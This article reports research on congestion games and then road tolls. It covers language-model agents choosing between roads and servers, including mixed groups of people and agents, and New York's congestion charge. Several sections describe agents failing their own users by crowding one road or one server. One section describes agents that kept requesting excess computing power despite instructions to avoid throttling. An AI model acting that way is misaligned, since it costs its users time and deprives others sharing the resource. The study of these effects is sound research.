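| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 min | 75 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 min | 78 min | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 min | 90 min | 5 of 5 |
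| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 min | 88 min | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 min | 83 min | 0 of 5 |

Reasoning prevented the older model from freezing, but the warning still lengthened its trips, more so at medium effort than at low. GPT-6 Luna at its default setting froze even without a warning. With the plain tip, 88 percent of its stated reasons in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, so it seems to have produced the warning on its own. A newer model that reasons before answering can therefore do worse here than an older one that doesn't.

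The small increases for Claude and Gemini hide a larger change in behaviour. Time above 60 minutes has two sources:

average trip = 60 + 160 · [(f − ½)² + variance of the daily share]

where f is the average share of agents that take the recommended road. Claude agents already avoided that road when they saw only the tip, with an f of 0.26, and the warning halved this to 0.13. The stronger avoidance added 12.5 minutes to the average trip, but steadier choices removed 9.8.

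The wording of the warning mattered too. GPT-5.4 mini's trips averaged almost 100 minutes with a more forceful warning, 95 with one paraphrase of the original, and only 83 with another. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) likewise found that the effect of a description can reverse from one model to another. A city could not safely assume that a message tested on one model would work on another.

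### Why groups of people stayed balanced

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online to play the same game in twelve groups of 20, for 40 days. Each person earned a bonus for shorter trips. The six groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Choosing roads by coin toss would give an average of 62.0 minutes in a group of 20, while groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes.

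Some people followed the recommendation on most days and others usually avoided it. These habits lasted from the first half of the game to the second, so individuals were not choosing at random. In the groups that saw the warning, 47 people said they usually took the other road because they expected others to switch, while 38 said they took the road that looked faster. The two habits roughly cancelled out, and people took the recommended road 51 percent of the time. Of 100 GPT agents that saw the same message, 98 took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of days.

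Copies of one model have trouble making different choices even in much simpler tasks. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4 percent of the time, while 16 language models, each paired with a copy of itself, did so 27 percent of the time on average. Pairing different models reduced the matches, so traffic might be more balanced if commuters used a variety of models. The benefit could be limited, however, because every model family that Ezaki and colleagues tested tended to avoid the recommended road when warned. They did not test groups that mixed models.

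Older models also did worse than people at sharing roads. In *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 15 commuters chose between local roads and an expressway. The average travel cost was 72 for people, 94 for GPT-4 and 99 for GPT-3.5. Costs varied much more among the models' commuters than among people.

### Mixed groups and who loses time

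In the last experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents. There were 24 groups of 20, eight each with 5, 10 and 15 agents, and every player saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many. The table adds the earlier groups of only people or only agents for comparison:

| Agents in the group | People taking the recommended road | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Everyone's average trip |
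|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |
| 20 | – | – | 96 min | 96 min |

The agents almost completely avoided the recommended road in all the mixed groups. Five agents on one road do little harm, because the 15 people can divide themselves so that each road carries about 10 cars. With ten agents on one road, the split is even only if all ten people take the other. With 15 agents on one road, the five people can't even out the split. That road then takes 80 minutes, while the five people on the other road need only 40.

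People found the empty road through experience. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people who took it rose from 62 percent in the first few days to 95 percent in the last ten. They didn't need to know how many agents they faced, and few did. Afterwards, they guessed on average that 63 percent of players had been AI when the true figure was 25 percent, and 69 percent when it was 75 percent.

Compared with the all-human groups, the five people who kept choosing for themselves each saved about 18 minutes a day, while each of the 15 seats that an agent took over lost about 18 minutes, for a net group loss of 184 minutes a day. If these results carried over to real commuters, people who delegated their choice would lose time and those who didn't would save it.

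This is the reverse of Ingolstadt, where selfish cars slowed human drivers. The large selfish fleet at the river crossing also left the faster road to human drivers, but it did so to shorten its own trips. In the groups of 20, an agent that switched from the crowded road, leaving 14 others there, would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44. These agents failed their own users, so they were not individually aligned in practice. The empty road they left was a positive externality for everyone else.

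A small test with other models had a similar result. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Each agent on the smaller side gained a point, and the rest lost one. When six agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and five on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the six scored 0.33 points less per round than the five. A single Pro agent among ten weaker ones seemed to have a slight advantage. Each result rests on only two or three runs, but the disadvantage of the six is easy to explain, since six of 11 agents are always the majority when they choose the same side.

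The same division of roads can last even if the people who choose for themselves reason perfectly. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) analyses a game with two routes in which some players follow the crowd. When followers make up at least half the players, new equilibria appear in which they all take one route and all the rational players take the other.

### How far the result carries over to real commuters

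The two roads in the experiment were identical, so the agents' only reason to prefer one was what they expected others to do. Real routes differ in length and capacity, and a routing agent would normally look up live travel times. Giving the agents travel times cut the average trip by only 9 minutes, but those times were from the day before. An agent that could see the empty road before leaving might well take it.

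The agents' prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which the instructions for people did not. This may explain part of the difference between people and agents, but it can't explain the 31-minute difference between the tip and the warning, because the agents received the same prompt in both cases.

In the mixed groups, the order of recruitment could have affected the results. Groups that needed more people filled first, so people who played with 15 agents tended to be those recruited last. The researchers' main statistical test assumed that the eight sets of groups were independent and gave a p-value of 0.004 for the link between more agents and a more uneven split. Some sets were recruited at the same time, and treating those as one unit raises the p-value to 0.06 or 0.25, although these are the lowest values such tests could produce with so few units. The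 arithmetic is more convincing than any of these tests, because fifteen agents on one road take 80 minutes whoever the other five players are.

The largest difference between the game and real life is that the agents had no clients. Nobody actually waited 80 minutes, and Ezaki and colleagues state that they measured costs for seats in a game. A real commuter who learned that her neighbours arrived 37 minutes sooner would probably stop using the agent, which would give its maker a commercial reason to fix it. The maker of the selfish cars in Ingolstadt would have no such reason, because those cars delayed people who weren't its customers. Costs to users may therefore be easier to correct than costs to others, provided that users can see them, since a user who sees only her own 80-minute trips might blame the traffic.

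### Warning only some of the agents

The warning can shorten trips if only some agents receive it. Ezaki and colleagues sent the tip and warning to part of a group and the previous day's travel times to the rest. In groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents, trips averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

The two messages push agents in opposite directions. About 69.5 percent of agents that see travel times take the emptier road, which is too many, but only 3.8 percent of warned agents do. If each agent responds as it would in a group where everyone gets the same message, and a share w receives the warning, the road attracts half the agents when

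0.695 · (1 − w) + 0.038 · w = 0.5

which gives a w of about 0.30. The best result in groups of 50 was close to this. With 12 agents warned, or 24 percent, the average trip took 63.5 minutes. The formula predicts 60.2, mainly because it leaves out the swings from day to day.

This remedy looks fragile. Sending the plain tip to all 50 agents gave 64 minutes, which is almost as good and doesn't require deciding whom to warn. The right share of agents to warn also depends on how a particular model responds, so it would change whenever commuters updated their agents. GPT-6 Luna at its default setting avoids the recommended road with or without the warning, so its users would need a different mixture of messages. The averages cover whole groups, so they don't show whether the warned or the unwarned agents had shorter trips. Agents can also receive different inputs that contain no traffic news,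 such as the distinct numbers that Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

### Language-model agents in Braess's network

On two identical roads, agents that serve themselves better also help the group, but on Braess's network they hurt it. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play 40 rounds on such a network, with and without the extra link.

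Each of the two original routes has a congestible road, where each driver loses 10 points for every driver on it, and another road where each driver always loses 210. When the 18 drivers split evenly, 9 to a route, each loses 90 + 210 = 300 points. A free bridge then lets drivers combine the two congestible roads. Taking the bridge is never worse for a driver than either original route, so at equilibrium all 18 take it, and each loses 180 + 180 = 360 points.

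The researchers varied how they described past rounds to the agents. An agent received either a full transcript of the game, including its own earlier replies, or a short summary. It learned either everyone's routes or only its own. And it learned either its payoff or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route that round. The table gives the average number of agents, out of 18, that took the bridge:

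| Information about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes and own payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own routes and own payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes and own regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own routes and own regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Whether the paradox appeared therefore depended on the description the agents were given. Agents given summaries of their own routes and regret behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the bridge route cost about 357 points. People came fairly close to the same outcome in a 2009 experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, whose design Goodyear and colleagues copied. On average, 14.8 of 18 people took the bridge, which cost about 328 points.

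Agents that received the most information, including full transcripts and everyone's routes and payoffs, were the furthest from equilibrium. Most of them avoided the bridge, although agents that used it lost only about 227 points on average, compared with more than 320 on either original route. In samples of the agents' reasoning, Goodyear and colleagues found that information about other drivers often led agents to predict the others' next moves and then draw the wrong conclusion. The warned agents on the two identical roads made a similar mistake.

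Before the bridge opened, summaries helped the group by spreading agents more evenly across the two routes. About 40 percent of agents with summaries took the less popular route, compared with about 15 percent of those with transcripts. Those shares correspond to splits of roughly 11 to 7 and 15 to 3, in which agents lose an average of 304 and 340 points each. After the bridge opened, summaries generally lowered payoffs because they made agents better at choosing the best route for themselves. The study tested only one model, and newer ones may respond differently to summaries and transcripts. But the reversal doesn't depend on the model, because any agent that learns to play this network well for its own user will take the bridge.

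## Language-model agents sharing servers and other limited capacity

A crowded road slows everyone on it, but a full server may reject some requests, so a few users have to retry and the rest are unaffected. Sharing servers, charging points or radio channels is still a congestion game. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language-model agents crowd these resources as they crowded roads. No people shared the resources in these experiments, so any harm to human users is inferred.

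### Two servers and an outdated status report

In November 2026, Ezaki and colleagues, who also ran the two-road warning experiment, gave 16 agents one job each. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could take, a lottery decided which ones it processed, and the agents whose jobs lost could try again. The researchers told each agent to finish its own job by the deadline and gave the group no common goal.

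Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was always two rounds old:

| Round | Jobs A could take | Jobs A could take, according to the report | Jobs B could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

All 16 jobs could still finish on time, with two done in each of the first two rounds, eight in the third and four in the last. This required agents to discover that server A was working again, act on that evidence, and spread their requests over both servers. Ezaki and colleagues tested these three steps separately.

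Agents could discover that A had recovered only if one of them tried it while the report still listed it as down. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9 percent of deadlines, although keeping B busy would have limited this to 50 percent. A 69-word note cut missed deadlines to 6.8 percent. It explained that A might start out unavailable, could recover once and would then stay up, but it didn't say when A would recover. With a reminder of similar length that only repeated existing rules, agents still missed 51.6 percent.

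The layout of the report also affected whether agents tried A. In a controlled test, a program sent every agent to B for two rounds, and the 12 agents with unfinished jobs then chose freely. Without the note, no agent tried A in 1,152 decisions. With the note and a compact report, about 1 percent of agents did. With the note and a longer report that gave each server its own timestamp, 58 percent of Luna agents and 99 percent of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A.

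The agents found it easier to act on evidence. In round 3, the researchers had the program send one agent to A, where its job succeeded, and then showed the remaining agents a record of that success. Haiku agents that had received only the reminder went from never choosing A to always choosing it.

### Nine jobs and eight places

That unanimity left capacity unused. Nine jobs remained for the last round, when A could take six and B two:

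| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 67% | – |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 100% | 67% |

If all nine agents choose A, six jobs finish, three miss the deadline and B goes unused. If only one agent switched to B, it would be certain to succeed, and the others' chances would rise from 67 to 75 percent. The split of seven on A and two on B is the only one in which no agent can gain by switching, and it completes as many jobs as possible. As with the two identical roads, agents that served their own users well would also have served the group.

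Identical agents have no way to decide which two should go to B. They receive the same prompt and can't see one another's choices, so each picks A with the same probability. Even at the best probability, about 74 percent, the group completes 7.40 jobs on average, because too many agents sometimes end up on one server by chance.

None of the five models tested reached 7.40 completed jobs. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to server A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent two thirds of its requests to the smaller one, and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine jobs remained did not reliably help.

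The success record could even reduce the work done. When A recovered to a capacity of only three, the record drew more Luna agents there and lowered the average number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, out of a possible five. But crowding didn't reduce the work completed when only six jobs remained or when there was time for another round. So a city or company can't conclude that anyone has lost out just because every agent chose the same server.

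A person with a job to run might benefit from the crowding. If nine agents crowded onto server A, she could send her job to B, which would take it at once, while A would have only a 60 percent chance of doing so. In the mixed groups on the two roads, people similarly found the road that agents had left empty, but nobody has tested this with servers.

### A different number for each agent

A number between 0 and 1, with no instruction on its use, was enough to spread some agents out. Ezaki and colleagues compared groups whose nine agents saw no number, the same number or nine different numbers. They used the same 24 numbers in both of the latter conditions and showed each one to nine agents, so only the grouping differed. The table gives the average number of jobs completed in the last round:

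| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

In a separate test with Sol, no agent with a number below 0.7 chose B, but two thirds of those with a higher number did. In a group of nine with different numbers, about three agents have a number above 0.7 and about two of them go to B, which is as many as B can take. If all nine have the same high number, most of them crowd onto B and the group completes only two to four jobs. Sol agents chose A about 73 or 74 percent of the time in both conditions, so a company that checked only how often each server was chosen would miss the difference.

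Sol's cut-off happened to suit servers with capacities of six and two. The researchers did not test whether Sol would change it for other capacities, so it might work less well with them. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku ignored its number until the researchers added a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B, which raised its average to 7.33 jobs. The same rule lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents it left free to choose also went to B. When a rule assigned every agent to a server, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs.

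A month earlier, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) examined how models use such numbers. Groups of four agents each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the share taking part and one third. Each agent's prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits and letters like those software uses to label records. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated the identifier as a number and mostly took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, although nobody had told them to use it.

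Four independent random choices would give an average loss of 0.056. With a separate random identifier for each agent, both models did about as well. With one shared identifier, all four agents made the same choice in about 90 percent of groups, and the loss rose to around 0.2. Telling the agents to choose at random and independently helped only partly, since 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous.

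Giving each agent a different identifier also failed when the identifiers began with their creation time, as they do in many databases. These identifiers all fell near the bottom of the range, so about 94 percent of agents took part and the loss reached almost 0.4. A company that wants to spread its agents out therefore has to give them numbers that are random as well as different.

Agents can also synchronize because they all read the same text. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, 17 agents moved around a circle after reading where the others were. Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini gathered in one place in all 12 runs when they read a numerical summary, and in none when they read the same positions as a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the opposite when each step moved them further. These agents had no goal and no resource to share, so gathering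 did no harm. But the format of a shared server's status page might similarly determine whether agents send requests at the same time.

Telling agents that they face copies of themselves is unlikely to solve the problem. *Do LLMs Beat Nash* (2026) reports that copies of one model do well in games that reward making the same choice and poorly in games that require different choices. Knowing that the other player is a copy gives neither player a reason to be the one that acts differently.

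### Seven small models and limited capacity

Sometimes there is no second server to switch to, so an agent can only request access or hold back. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that repeatedly make this choice about a resource that can serve C of them at once. If more than C request access, the system overloads. An agent gains a point if it requests access and there is no overload, or if it holds back and there is one. Otherwise it loses a point.

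The agents used small language models such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which could run on a phone or in a car. Each model read the number of requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program then turned the prediction into a probability of requesting access. Some agents followed their model's forecast and others tended to do the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, where N is the number of agents:

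| Level | Agents | Overload when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with an access rate of C/N | Lowest |
| 2 | Identical models that learn from their scores | Highest |
| 3 | Different models that do not learn | Roughly between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different models that learn | High |
| 5 | The same, and agents with similar habits form groups | High, but lower than level 4 |

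The order changes near C/N = 0.5. When the resource can serve four or more of the seven agents, levels 4 and 5 overload it least, and their overload rate falls to nearly zero as capacity grows. Johnson attributes the effect of groups to their size. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one agent acting alone, which limits how many try to use the resource at once when capacity is scarce. When capacity is plentiful, however, agents that move in groups cause larger swings in demand than independent ones. In a test with 15 agents, groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

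Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on C/N, and that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run "identical cheap firmware". The comparison doesn't support that advice. Level 1 contains no language model, and Johnson calculated its results for agents whose access rate was set to C/N, so that on average C of them request access. The agents at levels 3 to 5 know neither C nor N. Such firmware would match level 1 only if someone programmed in the number of cars and charging stations, and identical models that learned from experience would be at level 2, which did worst.

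The change near 0.5 may also have a simpler explanation than groups or learning. Johnson reports that at level 5 only three or four agents request access on average, even when the resource could serve more. Seven fair coins would produce much the same demand. Overload rates for coin flips follow from the binomial distribution:

| Capacity C | Overload with access rate C/7 | Overload with a fair coin |
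|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse at capacities up to three and better from four upward, so the order changes at half of seven without any intelligence involved. At C = 1, Johnson measured an overload rate of 91.5 percent at level 5, close to the fair coin's 94 percent. The overload rate does not measure unused capacity, and when capacity is high and overload is low, a resource that could serve six agents is serving three or four.

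Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails. At C = 1, level-5 agents that followed their model's forecast won 84.2 percent of rounds. But holding back during an overload counts as a win, and an agent that expects heavy demand will usually hold back. An agent that never requested access would have won every overloaded round, though the owner of an electric car gains little from such a win if the car doesn't get charged.

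### Larger models and similar models

Johnson's levels add learning and group behaviour to small models, so they provide little evidence on whether more capable models do worse. On that question, Johnson cites an earlier experiment, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), in which four agents competed for two places. Groups of larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models.

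If all four agents had decided by tossing a fair coin, they would have overloaded the shared resource in only 31.25 percent of cases. This is a more reasonable benchmark than level 1, because these agents knew both the capacity and the size of the group. Tossing coins would also have given them the highest expected scores that identical, independent strategies allow, so the overload helped neither the group nor the individual agents.

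The difference between large and small models is less convincing because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personality the prompt gave each agent and the method of adding randomness. Personality alone had a larger effect. When three large models competed for one place, the overload rate was 25 percent if all three prompts described a cautious agent and 89 percent if all three described an optimist.

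For a cleaner comparison, Chong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Flash-Lite the same prompt in the 11-player game in which the smaller side wins. All-Pro groups lost an average of 0.40 points per agent per round over two runs, and all-Flash-Lite groups lost 0.26 over three runs.

Similarity explains the loss better than intelligence does. Chong and colleagues calculated that six Pro agents sharing a rule that ignored the other five players would score 0.28 points less per round than those five, close to the measured gap of 0.33. The Pro agents gained no advantage here from private random numbers. Only 58 percent of their choices matched the simple rule of taking side A when the number was below one half, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

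The server experiment also suggests that more capable agents can make crowding better or worse, depending on whether they have something that lets them act differently from one another. Sol and Opus reasoned before answering but still crowded onto A, just as Luna and Haiku did. However, Sol was also one of the two models that used private numbers well.

### When asking for more always pays

On the two servers, crowding hurt the agents that crowded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a case in which an agent gains by taking too much. Five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each requests between 2 and 8 units per round, and more computing power improves its work. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server throttles everyone:

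units received = units requested · (20 / total requested)²

If each of the five agents requests 4 units, each receives 4. If one agent then asks for 8, the total requested rises to 24, and that agent receives 5.6 units while the other four drop to 2.8 each. Under this formula, an agent that cares only about its own work does best by asking for 8, the maximum, whatever the others request. If all five do so, the total requested is 40 and the server delivers only 10 of its 20 units, so each agent receives 2 instead of 4. Better reasoning wouldn't help purely selfish agents here, because each is already making its best choice.

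Every prompt told the agents to avoid throttling as well as do their own work, so they were not purely selfish. Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt: one put the agent's own work first, one put avoiding throttling first, and one gave neither priority. The last two reduced the waste, but throttling continued under all three. Some agents kept their requests high even after reports showed how much everyone was losing. Each run lasted only five rounds, which gave the agents little time to learn, but the incentive to ask for more would remain in longer runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that such systems may need hard limits or stronger coordination instead of better prompts.

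People who shared such a server would probably lose too. If the five agents requested 18 units in total, a person who needed 2 would receive both. If each agent requested 8, the same formula would give her 0.45 units, even though her request had not changed.

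## Charging vehicles for the delay they cause

On the overloaded server, each selfish agent did best by asking for the maximum, so better reasoning could not help. A price can help because it changes what is best for the agent. On a road, the price would be a toll equal to the delay a car causes other people, an idea Mehr and Horowitz trace to Pigou. The simulated cars in Ingolstadt trained on this same delay, but with a toll somebody pays for it in money.

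### The marginal-cost toll

A driver already bears the time of her own trip, so the toll has to cover only the delay she adds for other drivers. This marginal cost is x·t′(x), the number of vehicles on the road times the slope of the road's delay curve, converted into money. When drivers choose routes by time plus toll, traffic reaches the system optimum.

On Pigou's narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it, the slope is 1 and the toll is x hours' worth of money. At the optimum x is ½, so half the drivers spend 30 minutes on the narrow road and pay a toll worth another 30, while the rest spend an hour on the wide road for free. The average travel time falls from an hour to 45 minutes.

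The city has to calculate the toll from the traffic it wants. If it used current traffic, with everyone on the narrow road, the formula would give a toll worth a full hour. That toll would move everyone to the wide road, and the average trip would still take an hour.

No driver is better off yet. Each one used to lose an hour and still loses the equivalent of an hour, either all in time or partly in time and partly in toll. The whole gain, worth a quarter of an hour per driver, goes to the city as toll revenue. If there are 1,000 drivers and each values an hour at $20, the toll is $10 and raises $5,000 a morning. If the city sends every driver $5 regardless of route, everyone gains. If it spends the money on buses, bus passengers gain and drivers are where they started. If it wastes the money, nobody gains.

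### Who gets priced off the road

Real drivers value time differently. Suppose that an hour is worth $40 to half of the 1,000 drivers and $10 to the others, and that the wide road takes 70 minutes instead of 60. Without a toll, everyone still takes the narrow road and needs an hour. With a $10 toll, only the first group finds the narrow road worth paying for:

| Value of an hour | Trip before | Trip with the toll | Gain or loss | With an equal refund of $5 |
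|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 60 min | 30 min and $10 | $10 gain | $15 gain |
| $10 | 60 min | 70 min | $1.67 loss | $3.33 gain |

The second group makes room for the first, and the refund is its only compensation. The toll also doesn't distinguish urgency from income. Someone may refuse to pay $10 because she is in no hurry or because she can't spare the money, and traffic looks the same in both cases.

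### Separate tolls for automated cars

If automated cars need less road space than human-driven ones, they cause less delay and should pay less. Mehr and Horowitz charge each type a toll equal to the number of vehicles on the road times the delay that one more vehicle of that type would add for each of them. When the ratio of space needed by the two types is the same on every road, their tolls differ by that ratio, so a car that needs a third of the space pays a third of the toll.

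Charging human-driven and automated cars the same would be simpler, but it can fail to produce the optimal traffic pattern. In the paper's example, cars travel from A to B or from A to C, either directly or through the other town, and automated cars need a third of the space that human-driven cars do. The direct road to C is short but has little capacity. Working through the example shows that in the optimal pattern, this road carries mainly automated cars. Most human drivers bound for C go through B, while about a quarter of the automated cars bound for B go through C.

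That crossover can't happen if everyone faces the same tolls. Human drivers bound for C will go through B only if the road to B plus the link from B to C costs no more than the road to C. Automated cars bound for B will go through C only if the road to C plus the link from C to B costs no more than the road to B. Both can be true only if the two links together cost nothing, but the links take time to drive. Separate tolls make the crossover possible by charging a human driver 12.2 on the road to C and an automated car 4.1, in the same units as travel time.

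Total delay is 200.8 without tolls, 195.6 with the best uniform tolls for all cars, and 193.5 at the optimum. Uniform tolls therefore achieve about 70 percent of the possible reduction. A city might well accept this modest shortfall to avoid identifying every vehicle's type on every road.

Separate tolls have other limits that good cameras would not remove. If the space ratio varies between roads, Mehr and Horowitz can guarantee only that the optimum is one of the possible equilibria, and traffic may settle into a worse one. They also assume that everyone trades time for money at the same rate, and leave the more realistic case to later work. The discount for automated cars depends on shorter headways than these cars now keep. Judging by the freeway recordings from Chicago and Washington, the correct toll would for now be slightly higher for them than for ordinary cars.

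### New York's congestion charge

On January 5, 2025, New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street, except on the highways along the two rivers. The toll for a car is $9 a day at peak times (5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends) and a quarter of that overnight. The peak toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, according to 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC*.

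The official figures come from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). The MTA runs the city's subway and buses and receives the toll money, so it has an interest in good results. Slides published by the US Transportation Research Board (TRB) instead give speeds calculated from taxi and ride-hailing trip records. The Regional Plan Association, a planning group that supports the toll, estimated delays using the navigation app Waze, and the MTA reported those estimates after six months.

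| Measure | Change | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering | 11% fewer than expected without the toll | Official |
| Miles driven in the zone | 7.1% fewer | Official |
| Speed in the zone and on the river highways | 4.6% faster | Official |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | 23% faster | Official |
| Bus speed in the zone | 2.3% faster | Official |
| Speed of taxi and ride-hailing trips within the zone | 8.45 to 8.50 mph, or 0.6% faster | Trip records |
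| Delays in the zone | 25% lower | Planning group and Waze |

The evidence that traffic fell is fairly strong, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The expected number of entries is estimated from October counts in 2022 and 2023, and the figure for miles driven is the average of two models that gave drops of about 4 and 10 percent.

The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Delay presumably means only the extra time compared with an uncongested trip, so it can fall by much more than speeds rise. The official average includes the river highways, which taxi trips within the zone may rarely use. The improvement is probably too small to notice when crossing a few blocks of Midtown, but it is obvious at the Holland Tunnel, where morning speeds rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles per hour.

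Most drivers who pay probably don't get $9 worth of time back. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the first anniversary, mentions savings of up to 15 minutes each way. A driver who saves that much comes out ahead if she values an hour at more than $18, but one who saves 5 minutes each way would have to value it at more than $54. Pigou's road example predicts this, because the gain there also went to whoever received the revenue. In New York, that is mostly public transport users. The press release reports first-year net revenue of more than $550 million and says the programme allows $15 billion of transit projects to go ahead.

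Traffic does not seem to have worsened outside the zone, at least on the roads that the press release lists. It fell by 7.4 percent on the Cross Bronx Expressway and by 5 percent on the Brooklyn–Queens Expressway. The effect on air quality is less certain. The release cites a Cornell University study that found 22 percent less fine-particle pollution in the zone, but the evaluation found no significant change around the region.

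The $9 toll is only loosely related to marginal cost, because a driver pays the same for a short trip as for driving around all day. If the official rise in speed came entirely from the fall in miles driven, each mile driven in the zone delays other people by about 4 minutes in total. With the speeds from the trip records, the delay is closer to half a minute. At $30 an hour, the delay costs about $2 a mile on the first estimate and 30 cents on the second, excluding queues at the bridges and tunnels.

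### Taxis, trucks and automated vehicles

Taxi passengers pay 75 cents per trip in the zone, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50, in place of the $9 daily toll. An Uber's passengers have paid $9 in total after six trips. Driving without a passenger adds no charge, but it would under the per-mile tax that Washington, D.C., has considered for robotaxis.

Private cars, pickups and vans fell from 65.7 to 59.8 percent of weekday entries, including those on the river highways, while taxis and ride-hailing cars rose from 27.5 to 33.8 percent. The earlier count may have missed some hired cars, so the true shift could be smaller. In the slides, monthly Uber and Lyft trips fell from 2.89 million to 2.71 million as taxi trips rose from 1.24 million to 1.40 million. The lower charge for taxis may not be the reason, since MTA points to growth in app bookings of taxis that began before the toll. According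 to the slides, data on revenue by vehicle type appear only sporadically, so it is hard to tell who pays how much.

The evaluation's vehicle classes don't include automated vehicles. A privately owned automated car would presumably pay $9 like any other car, and a robotaxi licensed as a for-hire vehicle would pay per passenger trip. Neither charge would increase if the vehicle circled the block instead of parking.

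### The legal position

The toll remains in force. On March 3, 2026, Judge Lewis Liman ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully when it tried to revoke federal approval (Katersky and Charalambous, *Federal judge rules NYC's congestion pricing can continue, ending lengthy legal battle*, 2026). The federal transport department appealed in June. Its lawyers argue that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in a different court, and that an agency may in any case reconsider its own approvals (Colon, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, 2026).

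In July, a federal appeals court rejected two suburban counties' bid to stop the toll (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). The Town of Hempstead's constitutional challenge was still before a lower court in October (Colon, *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit*, 2026). Yet on November 18 the same administration offered other large cities $100 million for traffic programmes that can include congestion pricing (Nessen, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, 2026).

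### Paying with credits instead of money

Karma schemes are meant to give priority to people in a hurry, whatever their income. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, which nobody can buy or sell. When two people want the same slot, such as a place in a fast lane, each bids credits. The higher bidder goes first and gives credits to the other, who can use them later.

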